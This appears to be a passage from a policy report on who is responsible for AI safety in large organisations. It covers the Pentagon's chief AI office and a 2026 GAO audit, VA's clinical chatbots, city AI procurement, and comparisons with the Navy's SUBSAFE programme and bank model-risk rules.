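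### The CDAO moves down a level

The CDAO is the obvious choice to be responsible for AI as a whole. According to GAO, the department's directive gives the CDAO primary responsibility for policy oversight of AI.

The post has moved within the department several times. Its predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, opened in 2018 under the department's chief information officer, and Congress later had it report to the deputy secretary. A December 2021 memorandum then created the CDAO, who also reported to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* quotes the memorandum's aim of making the CDAO the senior official for "strengthening and integrating data, artificial intelligence, and digital solutions".

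Even then, the reporting lines were confusing. The CDAO was to supervise the Defense Digital Service, a team of software specialists. The chief data officer was to coordinate with the CDAO but, by statute, still report through the chief information officer. In November 2024 the department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, found that nobody had clearly defined the CDAO's roles and that key directives were still drafts (DoD OIG, *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2024). For almost three years, then, an Army officer who disagreed with the CDAO could reasonably have asked which rule gave the CDAO final authority.

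In August 2025 the department put the CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, its technology chief. Some analysts warned that this could sideline or bury AI work. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting second-in-command, told Federal News Network, in *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), that the opposite had happened. He credited the "unification of the innovation ecosystem" under the technology chief with letting the office move much more quickly.

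Mapes has a point about speed, since one chief can now settle disputes between the CDAO and the department's other innovation offices. In March 2026 the deputy secretary gave the CDAO oversight of the Maven Smart System, which also counts against the idea that the office had been buried.

The objections are stronger when the subject is safety. A deputy secretary can give orders to the Army and the Navy, but an under secretary sets policy in one field and has to persuade the services or take the dispute to a superior. Directive 3000.09 requires the CDAO to monitor AI in autonomous weapons and advise the secretary about it. The CDAO now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the three officials who approve such weapons for development.

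The CDAO now manages Maven, the department's best-known targeting software, and also oversees the rules for using AI responsibly. Managing Maven gives the office more power to fix it but makes the office a less independent judge of it. An official who owns a system needs control over it, so this is a reason to have someone else check the CDAO's work, but not necessarily a reason to take Maven away.

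### What the October 2026 audit found

GAO published the fullest public examination of this arrangement on 14 October 2026. It concerns "Responsible AI", DOD's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and a deputy secretary's memorandum turned them into six priorities in May 2021. A 2022 implementation plan divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each one to an office.

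The services and defence agencies, which DOD calls components, are responsible for most of the work, under the CDAO's guidance. One of the first tasks completed was for each component to name or hire a Responsible AI lead. In April 2026, four years after the plan began, the CDAO's records still listed 29 of the 64 tasks as incomplete.

Three of the CDAO's branches share the central work. The Responsible AI Division assesses and monitors AI to build trust in it, a second branch looks for gaps in policy by testing AI uses against existing rules, and a third plans to collect lessons from across the department. The Responsible AI Division had ten authorised posts, including an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's audit, quotes GAO as saying that the CDAO was "unlikely to fill vacant positions or increase staffing"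 while it restructured after the move to the technology chief. This is the best available evidence that the move has hurt safety work, although the department could hire once the restructuring ends.

Officials from the components were supposed to share information through a Responsible AI Working Council, which dates from 2021. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, while the CDAO's staff were busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that they had run into problems in those months that the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, were building their own system for governing AI and had trouble finding out what others did. The council has since resumed meeting, but it has no charter that sets out who does what or how often it meets, and GAO thought the meetings could lapse again.

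GAO also asked ten components about one AI use each, in a survey that ran from June to August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

- Nine components had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.
- Four respondents said that none of the requirements for their chosen system matched the department's Responsible AI priorities.
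- Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.
- Seven said that someone would continuously monitor the system's output after it entered service. The other three did not know.

The last answer is the most worrying, because model drift appears only after a system enters service. A Marine Corps respondent also complained that the department's Responsible AI tools were not available on classified networks, where some of the most dangerous uses are likely to be. An Air Force respondent said that suppliers did not disclose enough about the data or algorithms behind their proprietary models.

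Ten systems out of several hundred cannot show how common these gaps are, as GAO warned. CDAO officials thought their count of 378 uses was too low. The survey relied on respondents' reports about their own systems. It also predates the January 2026 strategy, so the gaps may have widened or narrowed since.

The audit gives some support to two rival explanations of weak oversight. Seven of the ten posts were empty, which would weaken oversight of a single planned system and also of many small ones. This fits the common-cause claim. The Air Force's difficulty in learning from other components is more specific to piecemeal adoption, because a department with one system would have had less to compare. The survey covered one use at a time, so it could not reveal a hazard that arises when two uses exchange data. To find one, an auditor would have to start with a decision, such as a strike, and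 trace it back through every tool involved.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. DOD agreed to both by email, and GAO lists both as open. A charter would keep the council meeting, but the council exists for discussion and would still have no power to stop anything. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering DOD to carry out earlier recommendations on similar problems. GAO had asked the department to set a timetable for defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department partly agreed and planned to assign codes to the relevant jobs by September 2026, but said it needed more money. By September 2025 it had sent GAO no further information. Until DOD works out who its AI specialists are, it will find it hard to move some of them into oversight.

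DOD does sometimes finish the part of this work that a central office can do alone, which is writing guidance. In 2022 GAO recommended improvements to DOD's AI strategy, and in March 2024 the CDAO issued guidance that included a yearly check on whether the strategy needed revising.

### Assurance goes to the security agencies

The June 2026 presidential memorandum lists "assurance" as one of its four aims, alongside adoption, adaptation and accountability. National security agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it, which is close to what an official responsible for the safety of AI as a whole would need. Agencies must also prevent companies from disabling or altering systems that troops rely on unless the government approves. This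 requirement addresses the Pentagon's complaint against Anthropic.

The orders that follow are narrower than the aim. By early October 2026 the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) were to write a joint strategy for AI risk and assurance. It must set baseline security practices that protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of important systems. Those are the traditional concerns of cybersecurity, and a model could satisfy all of them and still confidently mislabel a school. The defence secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence were also to submit standard methods for testing AI. These could cover errors as well as intrusions, depending on how the agencies write them.

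The memorandum does not mention the CDAO or the operational test office. It gives the Pentagon's share of the testing work to the NSA, an intelligence agency that specialises in codes and network security. The NSA is a sensible choice for finding ways to attack a model, but a less obvious one for finding out whether tired analysts accept the model's mistakes. Both documents go to White House officials before publication, and the testing methods may be classified, so the public may not learn whether the documents arrived on time.

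The memorandum says that commanders and heads of agencies remain responsible for protecting civil liberties at every level of command. This makes it hard for anyone to blame the software, but it does not give commanders a way to find out what the software did.

The memorandum also calls for a plan for computing resources that includes a test range for national security AI, if Congress provides the money. A shared range could be the first place where testers routinely try several services' tools together, but someone would need to choose which combinations to test.

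### Three new bodies

Congress had already tried to fill part of the gap with the defence act for fiscal 2026, which provided for three new bodies: a team from across the department to assess AI models, a task force on "sandboxes" (isolated environments where staff can try out AI safely), and a steering committee on the long-term future of advanced AI. The act set deadlines in April and June 2026 for starting them.

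The assessment team matters most for system-level safety, because it is meant to produce a common way of judging models. This would help an Army tester trust the Navy's findings, which testers currently don't have to read. But the same model can be safe for drafting emails and unsafe for ranking targets, so the team would also have to assess the systems around each model. The sandbox task force could help if its environments let testers connect tools from different offices before troops do. The steering committee is for planning, so it would be poorly suited to receiving reports of faults in tools already in use.

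A legal mandate makes these bodies more secure than the Responsible AI council, which could stop meeting for most of a year without breaking a rule. But they will still depend on the same scarce specialists as the CDAO's division. If they recruit from one another, the department will add oversight offices without adding people to do the oversight.

Hegseth has meanwhile been creating stronger managers for uncrewed weapons. In the summer of 2026 he ordered a portfolio manager for offensive and defensive unmanned systems who reports directly to the top of the department (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). That autumn he proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by December its planners were setting near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). If a drone attacks the wrong vehicle, there may soon be an obvious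 person to answer for it. But if a person approved the strike because another office's software recommended it, investigators would still first have to work out whom to ask.

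## Do hospitals, cities and companies show the same pattern?

The Pentagon may struggle to name a responsible person partly because it is a military organisation. Its services compete for missions, much of its work is secret, and delay is dangerous in war. These pressures are weaker in hospitals, city governments and companies. If they also adopt AI piecemeal and lose track of how their tools combine, the cause is probably something common to large organisations.

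### Why companies buy one tool at a time

Economists distinguish two ways for a company to adopt AI. A point solution is an AI tool that improves one task and leaves the surrounding work unchanged. A system solution changes several tasks to work together in a new way. According to UX Magazine's summary of an interview with Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, a point solution is easier to explain and approve, and is unlikely to threaten anyone important.

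Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021) also give a mathematical explanation in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*. They describe a retailer in which one department decides what to recommend to each customer and another decides what to stock. Without AI, nobody knows what a particular customer wants, so the first department recommends the bestseller to everyone and the second keeps it in stock. The recommendation is often wrong, but the two departments' decisions always match without them having to talk.

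Suppose the first department gets an AI that always identifies the best product for each customer. Its recommendations improve, but they also vary, and the stocking department cannot predict them, so it does best to keep stocking the bestseller.

In an example with invented figures, a shop's bestseller suits 40% of customers. If the shop is loosely connected, it earns $6 for a good recommendation and $4 for having the recommended product in stock, and it can earn either without the other. If it is tightly connected, it earns $15 from a customer when both departments get it right and nothing otherwise. Telling the stocking department about an unusual recommendation costs $1.

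| Average earnings per customer | Loosely connected shop | Tightly connected shop |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, and both departments rely on the bestseller | $6.40 | $6.00 |
| AI recommends, and stocking carries on as before | $7.60 | $6.00 |
| AI recommends, and stocking hears about it | $9.40 | $14.40 |

In the loosely connected shop, the AI makes every recommendation right, which raises earnings from good recommendations from $2.40 to $6. But the recommended product is in stock only 40% of the time, so earnings from having it in stock fall from $4 to $1.60. The shop still earns more overall, and no other department had to agree to anything. In the tightly connected shop, the AI is worth nothing until both departments change, but then it pays far more.

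Buying the tool alone can even do harm. If a good recommendation earned $4 and having the product in stock earned $6, the loosely connected shop would earn $7.60 without AI and $6.40 with it.

Amazon resembles the loosely connected shop, because a customer may accept a second-best product that can arrive tomorrow. Stitch Fix, which sends customers clothes each month, is closer to the tightly connected shop, because customers return clothes they don't like.

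Agrawal and colleagues assume that both departments want the company to earn as much as possible, so the problem in their model comes only from what each department can see, not from rivalry. This is close to Bendor and Hammond's point that people with the same goal can still fail to coordinate. The model suggests that even an organisation without the Pentagon's turf wars would tend to buy tools for single tasks.

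The model is about profit, but the second row of the table also describes a safety problem. Testing the AI would show that all its recommendations were correct, and testing the stocking department would show that it was working as it always had. A hospital could have the same problem if an AI improved doctors' prescriptions while the pharmacy kept ordering drugs based on the doctors' old prescribing habits.

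### When better predictions start an argument

People in an organisation may also want different things. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by the same three economists, works through an example from emergency medicine. It builds on an AI that two other researchers, Mullainathan and Obermeyer, developed from 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital. The AI predicted heart attacks substantially better than the doctors, who tested some low-risk patients unnecessarily and missed some high-risk ones.

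A doctor who suspects a heart attack can order a stress test for about $4,000 or go straight to cardiac catheterisation for about $28,000. Catheterisation is invasive, but it is more accurate and lets the doctor treat a blockage during the same procedure. A stress test is most useful when the doctor is unsure.

Agrawal and colleagues assigned illustrative values to each outcome for doctors and for hospital administrators. If a patient has a 15% chance of a heart attack, both groups prefer to start with a stress test. At 99%, both prefer to go straight to catheterisation. At 50%, the doctors still want the stress test first, but the administrators do not. A better AI could sort more patients into risk levels where the two groups disagree.

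The administrators could stop offering stress tests, but the doctors would probably resist, and a regulator might get involved. The hospital might need new billing rules or to protect its doctors better from lawsuits. An administrator who foresees all this may decide not to buy the AI, even though it would help patients.

The differences in the example are small, about $3,450 for doctors and $690 for administrators, and the figures are only illustrative. The example shows that such a conflict is possible, but not how common it is. It also helps explain which tools hospitals adopt. Software that drafts a doctor's notes changes nobody else's decisions, so it can spread through a hospital without an argument.

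This fits what Agrawal and colleagues describe in other industries. Banks, for example, have become better at detecting fraud with AI, but their overall way of working has hardly changed. Changing more than one task can also be slow and expensive. Agrawal and colleagues cite research which found that hospitals adopting electronic medical records often needed several years to save any money. Hospitals without many health technology specialists nearby still had higher costs and little benefit after six years.

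### How widely and deeply do companies use AI?

The best official figures for the United States come from a Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) used a supplement to this survey, covering November 2025 to January 2026, and found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or finance. These firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms use AI more.

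Use has grown since then. Willison (*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026) calculated from the bureau's data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees were using AI by early October 2026, averaged over six surveys. Comparisons with figures from before November 2025 are misleading, because the bureau used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function.

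Most firms that use AI use it narrowly. The supplement asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of firms using AI used it in three or fewer, according to the trade site TechInformed. Sales and marketing was the most common function, at 52%. Two-thirds of firms used AI to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported cutting jobs.

These figures fit the theory of point solutions but don't prove it. Each firm counts equally in the 57%, whether it has five employees or 50,000, and a five-person firm may have only three functions. A firm that uses AI in ten functions might have bought ten unconnected tools, which would be more piecemeal than using one tool in marketing. The survey measures how far AI has spread, but finding out whether the tools work together would require studying the tools themselves.

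*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. One possible explanation is that most firms added AI without reorganising their work, as factories once installed electric motors but kept the old shafts and belts. It could also be that the tools were not yet good enough, or that people hardly used them, since the executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

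A field experiment with 7,137 office workers offers a closer look at the mechanism. Over six months, regular users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant spent 31% less time on email but the same amount of time in meetings, according to a summary on the website State of AI. People readily changed what they could change alone. Changing meetings requires several people to change at once, as a redesign does, although six months may be too short for colleagues to drop a shared habit.

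### Tools the boss may not know about

According to JBizNews' account of the Census study, workers use AI at 23% of firms, while 18% of firms report using it in a business function. A survey that TechInformed compares with the official figures found that about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November 2025. Census Bureau researchers conclude that AI spreads both from the top down and from the bottom up.

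The gap between 18% and 23% may reflect some shadow use but does not measure it. A shop owner may be happy for an assistant to write emails with a free chatbot but not count that as the business using AI. The Federal Reserve's comparison of these surveys gives several other reasons why they differ, including question wording and differences in what managers and workers know. The difference in knowledge matters most here, because a manager who answers for the firm can report only the tools they know about.

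These surveys also provide little information about AI agents. A firm that runs 200 agents and keeps a full list of them would give the same answer to the Census Bureau's main question as a firm that has lost count.

Government agencies are a useful comparison because most must publish a list of their AI uses. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for former members of the armed forces, reported 40 uses in 2023 and 229 in 2024, according to the congressional testimony *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (Harris, 2025). By June 2026 the number was 367, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026). In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that VA's list was missing some required information and contained errors. By September 2025 VA had still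 not corrected it as GAO recommended. VA has a legal duty to keep the list and an auditor to check it, so a private firm with neither may well do worse.

### The chatbots in veterans' hospitals

VA also provides the most detailed public evidence on AI in hospitals. Its inspector general began a national review of chat tools in October 2025. VA staff could use two of them with patients' information: VA GPT, which the department built, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which is available to all VA staff. Neither is a medical product.

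In January 2026, before finishing its review, the VA Office of Inspector General warned in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that VA's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI. An "informal collaboration" between two officials drove the work on AI for health care. One ran the health service's National AI Institute, which had three staff, and the other was the chief AI officer in the department's technology office. They had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chat tools.

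The VA Office of Inspector General's full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), followed in June. Nobody could measure how much doctors and nurses used the tools for clinical work, so the inspectors looked for other signs. Two employees had made an application for sharing prompts, the instructions that users give a chatbot. It held 135 prompts, of which 79 were clinical, including 56 for writing clinical notes and 17 for summarising. An online discussion site about VA GPT had almost 11,000 active users over 90 days.

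Staff helped one another by sharing these prompts, but no one at VA checked how often the prompts led to errors. The inspectors cite a study of AI-written clinical documents in which 1.5% of the output was invented, and 44% of the inventions might have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The AI also left out 3.5% of the relevant clinical sentences. These rates of invention and omission are low, but a doctor is less likely to notice a missing sentence than a wrong one. The study also used its own prompts, so its figures may not apply to those that VA staff wrote.

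VA was much more careful with a similar tool, Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's appointment and drafts the medical notes. VA classed it as "high-impact", which under White House rules requires testing before use, continuing checks, training and human oversight. It did not classify the two chat tools this way, so none of these requirements applied, even when a doctor used one to draft the same kind of notes from a transcript. VA's AI leaders compared the chat tools to search engines. The inspectors called this analogy flawed because chat tools write new documents instead of finding existing ones.

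The Pentagon has a similar problem with software that ranks targets, which may or may not fall under weapons rules depending on where an office installs it. In both cases the safeguards are based on the product's official purpose, so the same work gets fewer checks when people use a general tool. A hospital that buys only carefully tested medical AI can therefore still have untested AI in its patients' records.

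The ordinary system for reporting accidents would not have revealed a problem either. VA staff submit about 180,000 reports of errors and near misses a year. The inspectors searched the system for mentions of AI and found none. This is very weak evidence that the chat tools were safe, because the form had no category for AI, VA had no way to tell which records AI had helped to write, and a safety manager might record a wrong dose without knowing that a chatbot had left out an allergy.

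Changing the form was difficult because VA shares the reporting system with the Defense Health Agency, which runs health care for the armed forces. The patient safety centre had asked the agency in 2025 to add AI to the list of causes but had not received a decision. The centre's AI specialist had also tried to contact VA's digital health office but got only one meeting.

The inspectors reported a risk but did not identify any patient harmed by the chat tools. They found several possible causes, including VA leaders' priority on getting the tools to staff quickly. One leader said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level", which matched White House instructions to remove unnecessary bureaucracy. This supports the common-cause claim, as does the AI institute's tiny staff.

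The neglect of the patient safety centre is different because the centre already existed and its specialist wanted to be involved. VA had the expertise but had not connected it to the offices introducing the tools. After the January warning, the department gave the centre a seat on its AI assessment committee and began working with the Defense Health Agency on a new category for reports. These repairs cost little compared with hiring dozens of experts, which suggests that some of the weakness came from poor connections between offices rather than a shortage of people.

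VA's health service accepted the three recommendations, one of them "in principle", and plans to complete the work by April 2027. It promised rules on the clinical use of chat tools, tests before use and continuing checks. But its regional and programme offices can still develop or buy AI without formal approval from either central AI team. The inspectors' review covered two tools that VA itself provides to staff. Tools that individual offices buy may be harder to trace.

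Hospitals have good advice on checking the AI they buy. Federal safety guides from 2025 recommend testing AI in real conditions with local data. Local testing matters because a model that predicts well at the hospital where it was developed may do worse on patients who are older, poorer or sicker. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals including VA's, recommends formal governance and a confidential way to report AI-related accidents. These recommendations are guidance, and VA's experience shows that an organisation can have such advice available and still give staff a tool it has not tested for their work.

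### How old purchasing rules choose a city's AI

Cities mostly buy AI from outside suppliers, as federal agencies do. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson and Dotan (2024) interviewed 19 employees who oversaw such purchases in seven US cities. They found that decades-old laws and habits largely determine which AI a city buys and who can make decisions about it. Some cities have begun to change how they buy AI to prevent harm from algorithms, but the employees described problems that these reforms only partly addressed.

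Purchasing rules are a natural place to put an AI review because a formal tender requires a city to describe what it wants and compare offers. But a review that starts with a tender can miss tools acquired without one. A department might accept a donated tool, buy one that costs too little to require a competition, or install an upgrade that adds AI to software it already has. Federal officials similarly received a chatbot with their building maintenance software.

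Even when a city asks questions, it depends heavily on the seller for answers. More than 600 public bodies belong to the GovAI Coalition, a group of mainly state and local governments that formed in 2023 to share tools for managing AI. Its best-known tool is the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about how a product works, what data it uses and how its maker tested it. Small cities can use the form instead of writing their own questions.

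*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from the public sector. Governments wanted the forms to help them judge risks and decide what to buy. Vendors often treated them as marketing or as a harmless chore. Many answers lacked the detail about design, testing and oversight that a buyer would need.

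Vendors had understandable reasons to hold back, since the forms are voluntary and many are public. A frank answer about a weakness could help a competitor or an opposing lawyer. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete and leaves each government to judge whether the answers are adequate. Kuehnert and colleagues still found the forms useful for starting a conversation, and recommend combining them with demonstrations, tests or outside reviews.

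The sample was small and drawn largely from people already involved with the coalition, who probably care more about AI safety than most buyers and sellers do. All the vendors had 200 or fewer employees, so a large software company might answer differently. It would have lawyers to write its answers, which might be more polished but no more revealing.

A more basic limit is that each form describes one product. A city could collect 30 excellent forms and still not know that its parking system and its benefits chatbot used the same outdated list of addresses.

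Contracts can give a buyer control over an AI tool as well as information about it. Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, argue that if a contract does not specify how people will supervise the tool, the supplier will decide. They suggest that buyers require a way to override each recommendation, a record of both the recommendation and the final decision, and approval of updates. Users should then test these features in realistic conditions, because an override button doesn't help staff who have no time to use it. Abbasi and colleagues have not yet tested their proposal with real buyers, but FEMA's trouble with a contract that did not let it demand tests suggests that the problem is real.

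### A college that cannot change its model

A study of student support shows how a public body's contract can give the vendor control of the model. Many colleges buy "early warning systems", which predict which students may drop out so that advisers can help them. The vendor chooses the data, the definition of success and the model. The college can usually adjust only the scores, although it is responsible for their effects on students.

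In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such adjustments could make the predictions fairer. They used 168,550 student records from one public college in Ontario, Canada, and a research model that they treated as if a vendor controlled it. They tried six published methods for correcting unfair results, none of which required access to the model's internals.

The methods moved errors from one group to another without consistently reducing the differences between groups. Two methods favoured groups that were already doing well, because the researchers' versions treated group size as a sign of disadvantage. Small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases in which the measures an administrator sees improve while the errors students experience stay the same or get worse.

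Part of the difficulty is that when one group of students completes its courses more often than another, it is mathematically impossible to satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once. For example, scores that mean the same thing for every group will generally produce different error rates in different groups. A college has to choose which kind of error matters most, and it can't choose well without seeing why the model makes errors.

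McConvey and colleagues illustrate this with two invented students. One is managing well, but the system flags her because of her postcode and because she is the first in her family to attend college, so she takes up an appointment she doesn't need. The other is an international student who is struggling with courses in his third language. Past international students usually completed their courses, so the system predicts he will succeed, and his adviser does not hear of him until he fails to register for the next term.

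The study is a simulation at a single college, so it cannot show how often real purchases end this way, but it shows how little a buyer can do with scores alone. The college has responsibility and some authority over how advisers use the scores, but the vendor has the information and the power to correct the model. A determined administrator could stop using the system, but that might leave both students without help. The Pentagon has some of the same problems with proprietary models, but far more money and bargaining power than a college.

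### Who pays for mistakes, and who sees them?

Organisations outside the military also adopt AI piecemeal, but the consequences may be different in the military. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026) that the constraints that normally slow a new technology are weaker in armed forces. In health care, doctors prefer proven methods and can be liable for harm if they rely on AI that is not yet part of standard practice. Armed forces, by contrast, have rivals to keep up with. Taxpayers pay for their failed projects, civilians on the battlefield suffer from many of their errors, and secrecy makes these failures and errors hard to examine.

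The contrast in speed is less clear than Sullivan suggests. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of Census survey data by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows that 27.6% of businesses in health care and social assistance used AI in late September and early October 2026, compared with 24.6% of all businesses. The sector includes small clinics and social services, so the figure does not show that hospitals in particular are fast. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that caution is holding the industry back. Sullivan also thinks governments are reluctant to let AI distribute civilian benefits, yet the VA's 2026 inventory includes systems that help process benefits.

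VA's handling of chat tools suggests that medical caution is real but uneven. The department was careful with the Scribe, which everyone recognised as a medical product, but much less careful with general chatbots that doctors were using for medical work. Liability may encourage this. A hospital that can say the doctor must check every note has less reason to test the tool, though the doctor has less time and information than the hospital to find the tool's typical mistakes.

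Sullivan is more convincing about incentives. Under the Pentagon's AI strategy, officials must reconsider the resources given to exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI. A unit can therefore lose resources by waiting, whereas most private firms can decide when to adopt a tool. Sullivan also treats the Pentagon's parallel contracts with four AI companies as a sign that it can absorb losses no business would accept. This is weaker evidence, because buying from several suppliers is also a reasonable way to avoid depending on one.

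Civilian organisations also leave other people to bear some of the harm from their errors, such as a patient whose note is wrong or a student for whom a call was never made. A patient can complain, sue or ask for the record, which gives the hospital a reason to be careful, but a student the system overlooked may never learn that it existed. People near a target in a foreign country usually have even less chance of holding the responsible organisation to account.

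Secrecy makes the biggest difference to oversight. VA publishes a list of its AI uses, which the Pentagon does not have to do. VA's inspector general began its review in October 2025 and warned the public three months later. VA started to make changes before the final report. Almost nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had not released its findings. A review of office software is easier to publish than an inquiry into a wartime strike, but people outside the Pentagon have had far less chance to press for changes than people outside VA.

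Errors in war are also harder to recognise. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal case, as Sullivan points out, but investigators often cannot establish who was in a building. Before the current generation of AI, military researchers attributed about half the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification. An AI tool that made the same mistakes could easily look no worse than the people it was helping.

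Openness does not help much if nobody records what the software did. Even without military secrets, commercial secrecy makes it hard for city officials to see inside a vendor's product. VA's inspectors could search all of its accident reports and still learn nothing about the chat tools. In principle, a hospital can go back to a patient's record years later and find out what went wrong, but VA's records would not show whether a person or a chatbot had written a note.

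## Would a single owner make adoption safer?

When nobody can see or correct how an organisation's AI tools combine, one office could be put in charge of all of them, but it would need the authority, money and information to stop hazards that arise from the combination. The Pentagon's understaffed chief AI office shows that a title alone achieves little. The US Navy's submarine safety programme and US bank rules on statistical models both come closer to giving a named office what it needs than the Pentagon's arrangements for AI do.

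### How the Navy certifies a submarine

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep test dive off New England on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, gave Congress the Navy's best explanation, which is that several weaknesses combined. A pipe joint probably failed and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment they needed to stop the flooding. Salt water short-circuited the electrics, the reactor shut down and the submarine lost propulsion. Then the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks failed, probably because ice had blocked its pipes.

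During the last overhaul, the shipyard had tested 145 of about 3,000 such joints, as many as it could without delaying the submarine, and found 14% below standard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been faulty.

Within two months the Navy had created a programme called SUBSAFE. It is deliberately limited to keeping water out of the submarine and making sure the submarine can recover if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fires, weapons and the reactor. Engineers identify every structure, system and component that matters for SUBSAFE's purpose, and strict rules apply to them.

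Anyone who works inside the boundary must sign for their work. The Navy keeps the records for the life of the submarine and, according to the Department of War, can use them to trace a piece of metal back to its quarry. The Navy will not certify a submarine with missing records, however good the work was. A repair team that opens a certified system must log its work and restore the system to its certified condition, so that a small repair cannot undo the original approval unnoticed.

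Three headquarters offices share control. Programme managers run the budget and schedule, a separate technical authority sets the standards and decides whether to allow exceptions, and a safety and quality office audits the work. The programme manager presents the evidence to a senior certifying official with the other two offices present, and any of them can halt the process until someone resolves the problem.

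The programme therefore divides the necessary authority, money and information among its offices instead of giving them all to one owner. Someone other than the person who answers for delays also judges safety. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, by contrast, both manages the Maven targeting software and oversees the rules for responsible AI.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. It has never lost a submarine with SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate it would have lost about 20 more by April 2025, when NAVSEA (2025), the Navy command that runs the programme, marked the 62nd anniversary of the *Thresher*'s sinking. The *Scorpion* sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, but it was not certified, and Rear Admiral Sullivan testified that the programme would probably not have prevented the loss. The comparison overstates the programme's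 effect, because the earlier period includes the cruder submarines of the First World War and much else about submarines has improved since. Still, six decades without losing a certified submarine is unlikely to be luck.

Success made staff complacent for a time, and a Navy review of the programme in the mid-1980s found them beginning to treat standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The safety and quality office had become independent only in September 1985, 22 years after the programme began. At annual training, staff now hear a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing. The Department of War later reported a lecture in which Sullivan still warned that complacency leads to another tragedy.

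Much of this would be hard to copy for AI. Flooding is obvious when it happens, but people may never discover that a strike hit a wrongly labelled building. An inspector can examine a weld, whereas a supplier can replace a language model every few months without disclosing how it works. The Navy also limited the scope to its own submarines, while Maven draws on data from many sources.

Some of SUBSAFE's method could still be useful. The Pentagon could choose one unacceptable outcome, such as a strike on a protected site, and identify every database, model and screen that might contribute to it. A new version of any of those models would then need fresh evidence of safety before anyone used it. SUBSAFE has already had to adapt to some software, because the Navy's newer submarines use computerised steering controls. But a submarine goes through full certification when it is new or leaves a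 major overhaul, and checks on that scale would not fit the Pentagon's target of delivering new AI models within 30 days of release.

### What banks have to know about their models

Banks have long used statistical models for jobs such as scoring loan applicants and detecting money laundering. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on "model risk", the danger of losses from faulty or misused models. The regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026.

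The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes how a well-run bank oversees its models. The bank keeps an inventory of the models it is using or developing, and names the people responsible for building, checking and monitoring them. It generally has each model validated before first use, including models from vendors who won't share their code. If it urgently needs a model sooner, it limits the model's use or watches the results more closely. It also does further analysis when it extends a model to a new purpose. The veterans' health service missed this step when doctors began using general chatbots for medical notes.

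The people who check a model need expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Regulators call this "effective challenge". A single owner would need most of the same things, plus a budget.

Under the guidance, banks should also consider "interactions and dependencies among models", and any shared data or assumptions that could make several models wrong at once. A bank that did this well would notice if two supposedly independent checks relied on the same outdated database.

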